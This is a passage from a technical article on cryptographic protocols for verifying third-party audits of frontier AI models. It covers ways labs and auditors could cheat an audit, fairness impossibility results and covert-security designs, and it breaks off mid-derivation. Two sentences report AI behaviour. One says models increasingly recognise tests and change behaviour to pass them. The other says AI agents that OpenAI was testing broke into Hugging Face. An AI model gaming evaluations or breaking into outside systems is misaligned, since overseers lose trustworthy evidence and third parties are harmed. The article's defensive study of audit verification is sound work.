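# Verifying third-party AI audits with cryptographic protocols when most participants may be dishonest

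## Who takes part in an AI audit, and how could each of them cheat?

In a third-party AI audit, an outside organisation examines an AI company's systems or practices on behalf of people who cannot examine them themselves. For the most capable systems, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". This information has to stay non-public because many details that matter for safety are also trade secrets or would help an attacker. The lab (the company that holds the AI model) shows them to an auditor, who publishes a conclusion. A regulator or customer then relies on that conclusion without seeing most of the evidence behind it.

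An AI audit works if the lab and the auditor are honest. If they are not, cryptography can partly help. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have designed protocols that let people who distrust one another compute a joint result, and check it, without revealing their private data. These protocols give their strongest guarantees when most participants follow the rules. But an AI audit has few participants, and they often depend on each other, so we cannot assume that most of them are honest.

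### The audit as a computation

In its simplest form, an audit takes the lab's model, the auditors' tests, and scoring code that everyone agreed on beforehand, and produces a verdict.

Suppose that a lab wants to release a chatbot, and that a regulator will allow it only if the model fails on no more than 1% of test prompts. A failure might be a usable answer to a request for help with a cyberattack. Two auditors, A and B, write 500 prompts each. They keep the prompts secret, since a lab that knew them could train the model to pass. The lab keeps the model's weights secret (the numbers that determine its behaviour), since anyone who copied them would have the product. Write M(x) for the model's answer to a prompt x, and let the scoring code s return 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The number of failures is then

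F = s(x₁, M(x₁)) + s(x₂, M(x₂)) + … + s(x₁₀₀₀, M(x₁₀₀₀))

and the model passes if F is 10 or less. The regulator stays outside the computation. It receives the verdict and acts on it.

Much of what auditors do has no such formula. Brundage and colleagues want them to judge the whole organisation, including its governance records, information security and internal use of AI, and to interview staff. They warn that a sound evaluation of one component can still lead to a wrong conclusion about the company. A protocol can protect the part of an audit that consists of running code on data, but it cannot make the tests themselves better, so the regulator in the example could get a misleading number even if everyone acted honestly. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) doubted that test results reveal much about behaviour in other settings,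 and evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it.

### Four ways to cheat

A participant can cheat in four ways: by supplying false inputs, deviating from the protocol during the computation, misreporting the result, or refusing to finish. The lab and the auditors can each do all four.

| Cheat | By the lab | By an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| False inputs | Submits a more cautious model than the one it will sell | Submits prompts that no model would fail, or invented results |
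| Deviation during the computation | Returns answers that the submitted model did not give | Applies different scoring code from the agreed code |
| Misreported result | Announces 8 failures when the count was 30 | Signs a report that it knows to be wrong |
| Refusal to finish | Disconnects when the count looks bad | Withholds its prompts or its signature |

False inputs, also called input substitution, are difficult to deal with because the cheater can follow every later step correctly. One auditor can do a lot of damage this way. Suppose the model fails on 2% of serious prompts. An honest audit would find about 20 failures and reject it. If auditor B contributes 500 harmless prompts, all the failures must come from auditor A's half, where the expected number is 10, and the model passes slightly more often than not. B has in effect doubled the failure rate the audit allows. An auditor with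 a grudge could instead make a flawless model fail by submitting eleven prompts on which the scoring code wrongly registers a failure.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how well an auditor can catch one form of cheating, in which the developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. They built 1,500 small classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) and trained a neural network, acting as the auditor, to tell real responses from substituted ones. They varied the number of queries, the size of the auditor's network, and how much of the classifier's internals it could see. Access to the internals proved decisive, and seeing the layers nearest the input helped most. The classifiers were tiny compared with a commercial language model, so the details may not carry over. Still, the result suggests that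 auditors who see only inputs and outputs (black-box access) may struggle to detect such substitutions. According to Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, outside assessors usually had only black-box access when that paper was written.

A lab and an auditor can misreport a result without stating anything false, by publishing a true failure rate but omitting a fact needed to interpret it, such as that the lab chose which prompts counted. Refusal to finish is even harder to detect as cheating, because it leaves no false statement to disprove. To an outsider, a lab that stops the audit at 11 failures looks much like a lab whose server has crashed.

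### Why one cheat can already be half

If the lab and auditor B collude, two of the three participants are dishonest. Cryptographers call this a dishonest majority, meaning that half or more of the participants may cheat, possibly together, as opposed to an honest majority, where fewer than half may cheat.

An audit with one lab and one auditor has an honest majority only if neither cheats, because one cheat is already half of the participants. To protect against cheating, a protocol for such an audit must therefore tolerate a dishonest majority, a term that includes the case where exactly half cheat. Some guarantees are then impossible, including the guarantee that the audit always produces a result.

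Adding auditors makes a dishonest majority harder to form. With four auditors and one lab, a dishonest lab needs two accomplices to reach three out of five. But this assumes that the auditors decide independently whether to cheat. Four firms that the same lab chose and pays may behave more like one participant than four. An honest regulator does not count toward an honest majority, because it takes no part in the computation.

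### The basic tools

A commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The lab computes it from the model's weights and a random number, and publishes it before the audit begins. If the lab later discloses the weights and the random number, anyone can repeat the calculation and see whether the values match, so the lab cannot switch models in between without someone noticing.

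A digital signature ties a message to whoever holds a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An auditor who has signed 500 scores cannot later deny having issued them. But a lab can still commit to the wrong model, and an auditor can still sign invented scores, because neither a commitment nor a signature proves that its contents are true.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, the lab might prove that the model it committed to produces at most 10 failures on the auditors' prompts, while keeping the weights hidden.

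Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result from private inputs without showing them to each other. In an audit, the lab and the auditors can use it to count the model's failures without the lab seeing the prompts or the auditors seeing the weights. In one common design, each participant splits its data into random-looking pieces and distributes them. The participants calculate on the pieces and combine only the final ones to get the failure count.

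A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that runs code out of reach of the machine's owner. The lab and the auditors load the model, the prompts and the scoring code into it. The hardware then uses a built-in key to sign an attestation, a statement of which code and data the TEE ran. For this step, the participants have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of one another.

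Finally, a public bulletin board is an append-only record on which everyone sees the same messages. It stops a lab from showing one commitment to the auditors and another to the regulator, and it lets people who were absent from the audit inspect it afterwards.

### Outside access to the leading labs in late 2026

The best-known audit arrangements of 2026 rely on contracts. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the only outside investigation, described by Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Anthropic made a similar commitment.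 Executives of six AI companies also signed a White House document that month, in which, NPR reported, they made a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic went further than its rival, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access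 tiers need its approval to publish.

Redaction can remove a lot of evidence even under good terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help competitors. METR disclosed the redactions and listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning that depends on it.

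OpenAI followed on November 16 with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can redact confidential information and request delays to publication. Its principles for assessors, on which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, had reported in September, already included time to fix findings before they appear. The other terms differ from one assessor to the next:

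- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months, as it sets out in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
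- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* it explains that OpenAI approves its embedded staff and decides on its requests for further access, and that it may publish no results about models OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full report.
- METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed.
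- Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics took this as a retreat from Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to speak to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors investigate. OpenAI has good reasons for several of these terms, since a company should screen people who will handle its most sensitive systems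 and fix security holes before they become public. But a company with something to hide could use the same powers to hide it, and an outsider cannot tell why a company is using them.

Auditors may have financial reasons to favor the labs they review. Reuters noted that labs choose their own reviewers. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing. METR has disclosed that free computing and work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools, which NPR raised as a potential conflict of interest. In *A Plan to Fund Independent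 Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud. They propose that labs pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and that the fund select and pay the assessors.

Auditors have had little leverage to demand any of this. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release but got four. A voluntary standard in the field states that at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power, and that changing this would take a law that requires outside evaluations and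 specifies how extensive they should be. Goyal and colleagues note that some bills in the US Congress would require frontier AI companies to undergo audits.

### What an outsider has to take on trust

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor must trust the company's claims. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. The best audits in January 2026, when they wrote, reached AAL-1, which they recommend as a starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and scrutiny of the company as a whole. At the top of the scale, auditors could rule out any materially significant deception by the company.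 AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilots to make them feasible.

The scale measures what an auditor can know about a lab, but a regulator also has to consider that the auditor may be compromised. Brundage and colleagues propose institutional safeguards against this: disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and audit firms, and an "auditor of auditors" that can withdraw accreditation. These safeguards make collusion riskier, but they don't let a regulator check a particular verdict.

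If the lab and its auditors in the running example worked on the terms of late 2026, the regulator would have to take the lab's word that the model it gave the auditors was the one it meant to release, and that the answers came from that model. It would also have to take the auditors' word that their prompts were serious, that they scored the answers as agreed, and that the redacted passages support the published conclusion. Of the four cheats, refusals are the best covered. Transluce, for example, will report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how this affected Transluce's conclusions. But that record also comes from the auditor, so if the auditor and the lab agreed to leave something out, the regulator would have nothing to compare it with.

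## What can an audit protocol guarantee when most participants may be dishonest?

The regulator's problem would disappear if the lab and the auditors could all confide in one incorruptible person. The lab would give this person the model, and the auditors would provide their prompts. The person would then run the tests, count the failures and reveal only the verdict.

Cryptographers call this imaginary arrangement the ideal world, and they use it to define security. A real protocol is secure if cheaters can do no more harm in it than they could in the ideal world. Cohen and Lindell (2017), in *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*, give an exact version. Take any group of at most t cheaters and any efficient strategy that they might follow in the real protocol. The same cheaters must have an efficient strategy in the ideal world that leads to an indistinguishable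 outcome:

|Pr[D(REAL) = 1] − Pr[D(IDEAL) = 1]| ≤ negl(κ)

REAL and IDEAL each contain everything the cheaters saw and everything the honest participants received as output. D is any efficient program meant to distinguish REAL from IDEAL. The term negl(κ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/κ as the security parameter κ (roughly, the key length) grows.

Even in the ideal world, a cheater can refuse to take part or supply false inputs, so no protocol can rule out either.

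### The separate guarantees

Privacy means that nobody learns more than the agreed result, though the result itself can reveal something about participants' inputs. If the protocol announces the number of failures F, and auditor B has entered 500 harmless prompts, then B learns that all F failures came from auditor A's prompts. B could learn this in the ideal world too, so it does not count as a breach.

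Correctness means that F equals the number of times the submitted model failed on the submitted prompts, so a lab cannot change a count of 30 failures to 8.

Independence of inputs means that cheaters must choose their data without knowing anyone else's. The lab cannot pick its model after seeing the prompts. Without this guarantee, B could also copy A's encrypted prompts without being able to read them. Each failure would then count twice, and a model that failed six of A's prompts would be rejected for twelve failures.

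The remaining guarantees concern who receives the result, and here the definitions differ in what the trusted person lets cheaters do:

- Under guaranteed output delivery, no one can stop the trusted person. If a participant sends nothing, the trusted person fills in a default input and sends everyone the result. The lab cannot prevent the auditors from learning that its model failed.
- Under fairness, a cheater can call off the computation, but only before anyone has learned the result. The lab can walk away from the audit, but it cannot walk away because of the verdict.
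- Under security with abort, the cheaters receive the result first and then decide whether the honest participants get it too. The lab can see that it has 11 failures and disconnect. If the protocol also has identifiable abort, the honest participants at least learn the identity of one cheater.

Guaranteed output delivery implies fairness, because cheaters cannot be the only ones to learn a result that everyone receives. But a protocol can be fair without guaranteeing output. Cohen and Lindell turn any protocol with guaranteed delivery into one that is only fair by adding an opening round in which everyone must send "OK". Any participant can block the computation by staying silent in that round, but only then, when no one has learned anything about the result.

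### Why stopping early can pay

If most participants are honest, a protocol can provide all of these guarantees, given a channel that delivers the same messages to everyone. With a dishonest majority, it cannot guarantee fairness, and therefore cannot guarantee delivery either. The proof concerns coin flipping, a much simpler task than an audit, but audits may also need shared coin flips, for instance to draw a random sample of prompts that neither the lab nor the auditor can influence.

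Suppose the lab and the auditor flip a coin together. The lab commits to a secret bit, the auditor announces a bit, and the lab then opens its commitment. The result is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. The lab knows the result before it opens the commitment, so it can stop if it wants a 0 and sees a 1. If the auditor then flips a coin alone, the lab has had two chances at a 0 and gets a 0 with probability 3/4.

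*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proves that there is always a good moment to stop, even in a longer exchange where both sides learn the outcome gradually. The argument below is for a protocol of r rounds. In each round, the lab sends a message and the auditor replies.

1. Either side may fall silent at any time, so the other always needs a fallback bit to output in that case. Call the lab's fallback at the start of round i pᵢ, and the auditor's fallback after the lab's message in that round qᵢ. The final outputs are pᵣ₊₁ and qᵣ.
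2. Before the first message, the fallbacks p₁ and q₀ are independent. If both are fair coins, they agree half the time. At the end, the outputs should always agree. Agreement therefore has to rise from 1/2 to 1 during the protocol, and in some round it must rise noticeably.
3. In that round, one side briefly knows more than the other. A lab that wants a 0 plays honestly until then and looks at pᵢ. If pᵢ is 0, it sends its next message and quits, which leaves the auditor with qᵢ. If pᵢ is 1, it quits at once, which leaves the auditor with the older value qᵢ₋₁, on which the lab's latest information has had no influence.
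4. Each side can use this strategy in each round to aim for a 0 or a 1, which makes 4r strategies. Cleve adds one more, in which the lab never sends anything. The biases that the four strategies for round i produce add up to Pr[pᵢ₊₁ = qᵢ] − Pr[pᵢ = qᵢ₋₁], which is exactly how much agreement rises in that round.
5. Added over all rounds, the intermediate terms cancel. If the final outputs agree with probability 1/2 + δ, the 4r + 1 biases sum to at least δ, so at least one strategy shifts the auditor's or the lab's coin by δ/(4r + 1) or more.

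For a protocol of 100 rounds whose outputs always agree, δ is 1/2 and the guaranteed shift is 0.5/401, or about 0.12 percentage points. That is small, but the definition of security requires the shift to become negligible, and it shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, r. Cleve also described a protocol in which a cheater's bias shrinks roughly as 1/√r, so participants can reduce the bias by running more rounds but can't eliminate it.

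The cheater follows the protocol and then stops. This breaks no encryption, so stronger cryptography would not help. The result extends to larger groups if the cheaters can talk privately among themselves, because each half of the participants can then act as one side. In an audit with a lab and three auditors, the lab and one dishonest auditor are enough to carry out the attack.

### Results that can still be fair

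Cleve's theorem rules out a general method for making every computation fair when half the participants may cheat. It also rules out computing some particular functions fairly, such as whether two parties' bits differ (the exclusive or, XOR). If two parties could compute XOR fairly, each could enter a random bit and the result would be a fair coin toss, which the theorem shows is impossible.

For two decades, cryptographers took this to mean that nothing interesting could be fair without an honest majority, but *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) gave counterexamples. One is the "millionaires' problem", in which Alice and Bob want to know whether Alice is richer without revealing their wealth. In the protocol, each learns the answer in the round whose number equals their own wealth in millions. Suppose Alice has i million, learns the answer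 in round i and quits in round k, before Bob has learned it. Bob then computes the answer himself, assuming Alice has k million. Because he was still waiting, his own wealth is at least k million, and k is at least i. The true answer is therefore "no", which is also what Bob computes, so Alice gains nothing by quitting.

This covers one useful part of an audit. Suppose that auditors A and B have already tested the model separately and want to know only whether the failures they found total more than 10. They can record any count above 10 as 11, so each has just 12 possible inputs. They then need to determine whether A's count is greater than 10 minus B's. This is the millionaires' problem, which a protocol of about a dozen rounds can solve fairly.

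A full audit is harder because the method of Gordon and colleagues needs as many rounds as there are possible inputs, and the number of possible models is astronomical. The method also requires that the function contain no XOR pattern, meaning two inputs for each side where matched pairs give one result and mismatched pairs give the other. An audit verdict contains many such patterns, since one model may pass a set of biology prompts and fail a set of hacking prompts, while another does the opposite. Gordon and colleagues found a different protocol for some functions with this pattern, so the pattern alone does not prove that a fair audit is impossible, but a designer should not count on one.

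*Complete Fairness in Multi-party Computation without an Honest Majority* (Gordon and Katz, 2009) presents two functions that more than two participants can compute fairly, however many of them cheat. Auditors who have already reached their own conclusions could use either function.

The Boolean OR of the participants' bits is 1 if at least one of them entered a 1, for example if any auditor found a critical failure. The protocol for computing it works for any number of participants. They commit to their bits and compute the answer, and if someone quits, the others remove that participant and compute it again. If any cheater entered a 1, the answer would have been 1 whatever the honest participants entered, so the cheaters learned nothing about the honest bits from it. If all the cheaters entered 0, they may have learned something, but removing a 0 does not change the answer, so the honest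 participants still get it.

Three-party majority answers whether at least two of three participants entered a 1, for example whether most of three auditors would pass the model. To compute it, the participants reveal a sequence of fallback values, each of which two of them would output if the third quit. Early values use a random vote in place of the missing one. From a secretly chosen round onward, they equal the true result. The switch has a one-in-five chance of happening in each round, and a cheater watching the values cannot tell for certain whether it has happened. Dachman-Soled's *Revisiting Fairness in MPC* later presented fair protocols for a wider class of yes-or-no questions among many participants.

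### How the number of cheaters matters

Cohen and Lindell worked out how fairness and guaranteed output delivery depend on the number of cheaters and on whether the participants have a broadcast channel, which ensures that everyone receives the same message from a sender.

| Cheaters (t) among n participants | If a lab and four auditors take part | With a broadcast channel | Without a broadcast channel |
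|---|---|---|---|
| t < n/3 | 1 | Guaranteed output delivery for every function | Guaranteed output delivery for every function |
| n/3 ≤ t < n/2 | 2 | Guaranteed output delivery for every function | Fairness for every function; guaranteed output delivery for OR but not for three-party majority |
| t ≥ n/2 | 3 or 4 | Fairness for some functions only; each of these can also have guaranteed output delivery | Fairness for the same functions; guaranteed output delivery for OR but not for three-party majority |

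In the running example of one lab and two auditors, a single cheater puts the audit in the middle row, and two put it in the bottom row.

Majority fails in the right-hand column because a protocol that always computed it would let three parties build a broadcast channel out of private messages. Earlier work had shown this to be impossible when a third or more of the participants may cheat. To build the channel, one party, the sender, would tell the other two a bit, and all three would enter the bit they had sent or heard into the majority computation. If the sender told the others different bits, they would still receive the same majority. If one receiver lied, the two honest inputs would outvote it. Cohen and Lindell found that 110 of the 256 possible yes-or-no functions of three bits face the same obstacle.

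Auditors can get a broadcast channel fairly easily by using either a public bulletin board or a set of signing keys that everyone has verified in advance. Fairness is a harder problem, because some functions can't be computed fairly no matter how much the participants communicate.

A designer may not know whether most participants will be honest. *On Achieving the "Best of Both Worlds" in Secure Multiparty Computation* (Ishai, Katz and colleagues, 2010) points out that the usual protocols for an honest majority become completely insecure if the majority is dishonest, while protocols built for any number of cheaters let a single cheater block the result. A hybrid would guarantee a result when most participants are honest and provide security with abort when they are not. For the lab and four auditors, it would guarantee a verdict with up to two cheaters and give a correct verdict or none with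 three or four. Ishai and colleagues proved that no such protocol exists for functions in general, but they obtained positive results for weaker combinations of the two guarantees.

Gordon and Katz describe one compromise from this line of work. A dishonest majority gains no more than it would in a fair ideal world where it could query the trusted person several times with different inputs, and the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of cheaters. Repeated queries may be harmless when the participants are adding up numbers, but in an audit they could let a lab with accomplices find out which of several models would pass.

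### Replacing a missing input

Cohen and Lindell also proved that fairness and identifiable abort together yield guaranteed output delivery. If a run of a protocol with both properties aborts, nobody has learned the result and all honest participants agree on one cheater. They exclude that cheater, replace its input with a default and start again. Each failed run removes another cheater, so with t cheaters the participants have a result after at most t + 1 runs.

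This procedure needs both conditions. Without fairness, a cheater could see the result, quit, and let its accomplices try other inputs in the next run. Without identification, the honest participants would not know whose input to replace and might discard an honest participant's data. (With only two participants, each knows who stopped.) A broadcast channel makes identification possible, because participants can attach a zero-knowledge proof of correct behaviour to each message of a fair protocol. This is why the middle column of the table treats fairness and guaranteed delivery as equivalent.

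In an audit, a good default input is hard to choose when an auditor quits. If auditor B quits, the others can drop its prompts and allow 5 failures in 500 instead of 10 in 1,000, but a model that fails on 2% of serious prompts would then pass about 7% of the time instead of 1%. They could instead replace B's prompts with published ones, but the lab may have trained its model on those.

If the lab withholds its model, no sensible default can replace it. A default model that never answers would pass because it produces no failures, while one that answers every dangerous request would fail. Either result would satisfy the formal definition of guaranteed output delivery, but the regulator's verdict would be about a default model that nobody intends to sell.

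### A default verdict

The regulator can instead decide in advance that an abort means "not certified". Cohen and Lindell provide a theory for this, based on what they call default-output functions. In such a function, every participant can force the same result by choosing a suitable input, whatever the others enter. OR is one, because anyone can force a 1 by entering 1. If participants can compute such a function fairly, they can also guarantee its output by announcing the default result whenever someone quits, since the quitter could have forced that result anyway.

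The rule "pass if F is 10 or less" does not have this property, because an auditor with serious prompts cannot make a good model fail. But it is easy to add. Let the lab and both auditors each enter a consent bit, c, and define

certified = c(lab) AND c(A) AND c(B) AND (F ≤ 10)

Anyone who enters 0 forces "not certified". Quitting then has the same effect on the verdict as an open veto.

The theorem still requires a fair protocol, and a full audit probably cannot be fair if everyone is to receive the verdict. Under the weaker guarantee of security with abort, a cheater sees the verdict before deciding whether to quit, but this helps it little. A lab that sees "not certified" gains nothing by quitting, because its model stays uncertified. A hostile auditor that sees "certified" can quit to block certification, but it could have done so without seeing the verdict. It gains only the knowledge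 that the model would have passed.

This holds only if the protocol reveals the verdict and nothing else. If it also reveals F, a lab with 10 failures might quit rather than have such a narrow pass on record. The regulator must also treat an abort as seriously as a failed test. Otherwise, a lab that is about to fail will always disconnect.

Retries can undo the benefit of an audit protocol. A model that fails on 1.2% of serious prompts should not be certified, but it passes a 1,000-prompt test by luck about 35% of the time. If the lab can abort after each bad result and start again with new prompts, its chance of passing within three attempts rises to about 72%. The regulator therefore has to count an aborted audit as an attempt.

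A default verdict also lets any participant block an honest lab, and a broken server can do the same by accident. And a verdict of "not certified" hurts only a lab that needs a certificate. If the lab already sells the model, or uses it only internally where no law requires an audit, it may be happy to leave the audit unfinished. For a recall decision, the default would have to be that the model comes off the market unless the lab completes the test.

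### Sending the verdict only to the regulator

If only the regulator receives the verdict, and publishes it once the computation is over, the lab cannot quit the computation after seeing the verdict. Fairness is then no longer an issue, because only one party receives an output. But this does not by itself guarantee delivery of the verdict to the regulator.

Halevi, Rabin and colleagues proved that when most participants may be dishonest, a protocol cannot always guarantee a result to a single receiver without leaking extra information. In their main example, two parties each choose a number from 1 to 3, and a third party, the receiver, learns the number if the two match and nothing otherwise. If the first party chooses at random, the second party and the receiver together should be able to learn its choice for certain only one time in three, by guessing right. But a protocol with guaranteed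 delivery has to produce a result even if the second party quits, using some other number in its place. The second party can therefore wait until it and the receiver know something about the outcome, and then quit. The receiver finishes the protocol with the first party, so the conspirators learn something about the results for two different numbers, which raises their chance of success noticeably above one third. Halevi and colleagues call this the "double-dipping attack". Their proof uses fallback values much as Cleve's does.

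In an audit, the attack would require a corrupt regulator, or at least a corrupt official with access to its data. Working with auditor B, this official could learn the verdict on B's real prompts and then the verdict on the substitutes, and infer something about the model or A's prompts. Small changes in what the regulator learns can determine whether such an attack is possible. Suppose the regulator wants to know which of an auditor's prompts appear in a sample of the lab's training data, where the two lists have the same fixed length and cover less than half of all possible items. A fully secure protocol can reveal how many items match, but none can reveal which ones.

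Delivery is much easier to guarantee if the regulator is honest. The participants compute the verdict in random-looking pieces and send them to the regulator. Since the lab sees only its own piece, it has learned nothing about the verdict when it decides whether to quit, and the others can safely start again without it. But they still need a default input to replace the lab's model.

Consent bits prevent double-dipping by letting each participant other than the receiver force the verdict "not certified". If anyone quits, the regulator records that verdict and nobody runs the computation again. Halevi and colleagues showed that a computation with one receiver can have full security against any number of cheaters, even if the receiver is among them, as long as all but at most one of the other participants can force the distribution of the output, a condition that consent bits meet. The proof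 deals with cheaters who can only stop early, but a standard technique extends it to those who deviate in other ways.

The regulator would have to join the protocol for this and hold one piece of the verdict, even though it contributes no data. The lab and the public would also have to trust the regulator to announce the verdict it received.

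## How can a protocol detect cheating, name the cheater and prove it to outsiders?

A protocol that cannot force a dishonest lab to finish an audit can still make cheating risky. How risky depends on what the honest participants can learn and prove when someone cheats. They may know only that someone tampered with the result, they may know who did it but be unable to convince the regulator, or they may have evidence that anyone can check.

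### Catching a cheater some of the time

Cryptographers traditionally design protocols against one of two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest participant follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives, while a malicious participant may do anything. Protocols against semi-honest participants are fast but give little protection, and in the mid-2000s very few protocols against malicious ones were efficient enough to use. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007) proposed a model between the two, for participants who are willing to cheat but don't want to be caught. It had in mind companies and institutions that bad press would seriously harm, which describes most AI labs and audit firms.

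In a protocol with covert security, an attempt to cheat may succeed, but the honest participants detect it with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor ε. Cheating means doing something that would be impossible in the ideal world, where a trusted person does the computation. A lab cheats if it reads the auditors' secret prompts or changes a count of 30 failures to 8. Entering the wrong model does not count as cheating, because a lab could do that in the ideal world too.

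The definition cannot simply require that the auditors catch every dishonest lab with probability ε. Aumann and Lindell give the example of a participant that behaves honestly with probability 0.99 and cheats otherwise. No protocol can catch it more than 1% of the time, because the rest of the time there is nothing to catch. They therefore tie detection to the cheating itself:

Pr[all honest participants name the same cheater] ≥ ε × |Pr[D(IDEAL) = 1] − Pr[D(REAL) = 1]| − negl(κ)

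The difference between the bars measures how far the cheaters got beyond what the ideal world allows. The ordinary definition of security requires this difference to be negligible. Covert security allows it to be larger, but only if the cheaters' risk of detection rises in proportion. With ε = 1/2, a lab that cheats successfully in 1% of its audits must expect the auditors to catch it in at least 0.5% of its audits.

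Aumann and Lindell considered a simpler definition that covers only cheaters whose messages look honest. They rejected it because two sets of messages can differ without there being a practical way to detect the difference, and because it would guarantee nothing about a participant willing to run a one-in-a-million risk of being caught. In their final version, the protocol must identify the cheater to the honest participants, with only a negligible probability of naming an honest one. Otherwise, a cheater could blame the accusation on a fault in the protocol.

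The definition comes in three strengths, which differ in what a cheater stands to gain:

| Formulation | When the cheater decides whether to cheat | What it can gain if the others catch it | What it can gain if it escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed simulation | Possibly after learning something about the others' data or the result | Others' private data | Others' private data, a false result |
| Explicit cheat | Before it learns anything | All the others' private data | All the others' private data, any result it likes |
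| Strong explicit cheat | Before it learns anything | Nothing | All the others' private data, any result it likes |

In an audit, the weakest version could let a lab look at the prompts and cheat only if its model was about to fail. Under the middle version, the lab has to decide whether to cheat before it sees the prompts, but it may get them even if the auditors catch it, and it can train its next model on them. The journal version of *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) compares this to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. An audit with secret prompts needs the strongest version, since the prompts are worth stealing even if the lab loses its certificate. When ε equals 1, this version amounts to full security against malicious participants, with abort.

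### Opening all the copies but one

Aumann and Lindell's protocol for two participants builds on scrambled circuits (the literature calls them garbled circuits), an invention of Andrew Yao. With one lab and one auditor, a scrambled circuit works as follows:

1. The two sides write the computation as a circuit of simple logic gates, such as AND and OR. The gates are connected by wires, each of which carries a 0 or a 1.
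2. For every wire, the lab picks two random keys, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. For every gate, it makes a small table of encrypted keys. Someone who holds one key for each incoming wire can decrypt exactly one entry, which is the correct key for the outgoing wire.
3. The auditor needs one key for each input bit. The lab sends the keys for its own bits, which look random. For the auditor's bits, they use oblivious transfer, a protocol in which one side offers two messages and the other receives the one it chooses, without revealing its choice.
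4. The auditor decrypts its way through the circuit, gate by gate, and reads off the result. Along the way it sees only meaningless keys.

A dishonest lab can scramble a different circuit, for example one that always outputs "pass", and the auditor cannot tell by looking at it. So the lab must send several copies, each scrambled with fresh random numbers. The auditor picks one copy at random to use, and the lab opens the others by revealing how it made them. The lab does this before sending the keys for its own input, so the opened copies reveal nothing about the model.

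The lab can use a bad circuit undetected only if it guesses which copy the auditor will leave unopened. With ℓ copies, it guesses correctly with probability 1/ℓ, so the detection rate ε is 1/2 with two copies and 9/10 with ten. A detection rate of 99% requires 100 copies, and each extra copy requires as much work as the first.

The lab can also attack the keys. Suppose it offers a valid key for 0 and a useless one for 1 in the oblivious transfer for one of the auditor's bits. If the bit is 0, everything works. If it is 1, the auditor cannot decrypt the circuit, and its complaint tells the lab what the bit was. To prevent this, the auditor splits each input bit into m random bits that combine (by XOR) to the real one. Any m − 1 of these are pure noise, so a lab that tampers with only a few keys learns nothing useful, and one that tampers with all m will almost certainly run into a complaint.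 The journal version puts both defences into one formula:

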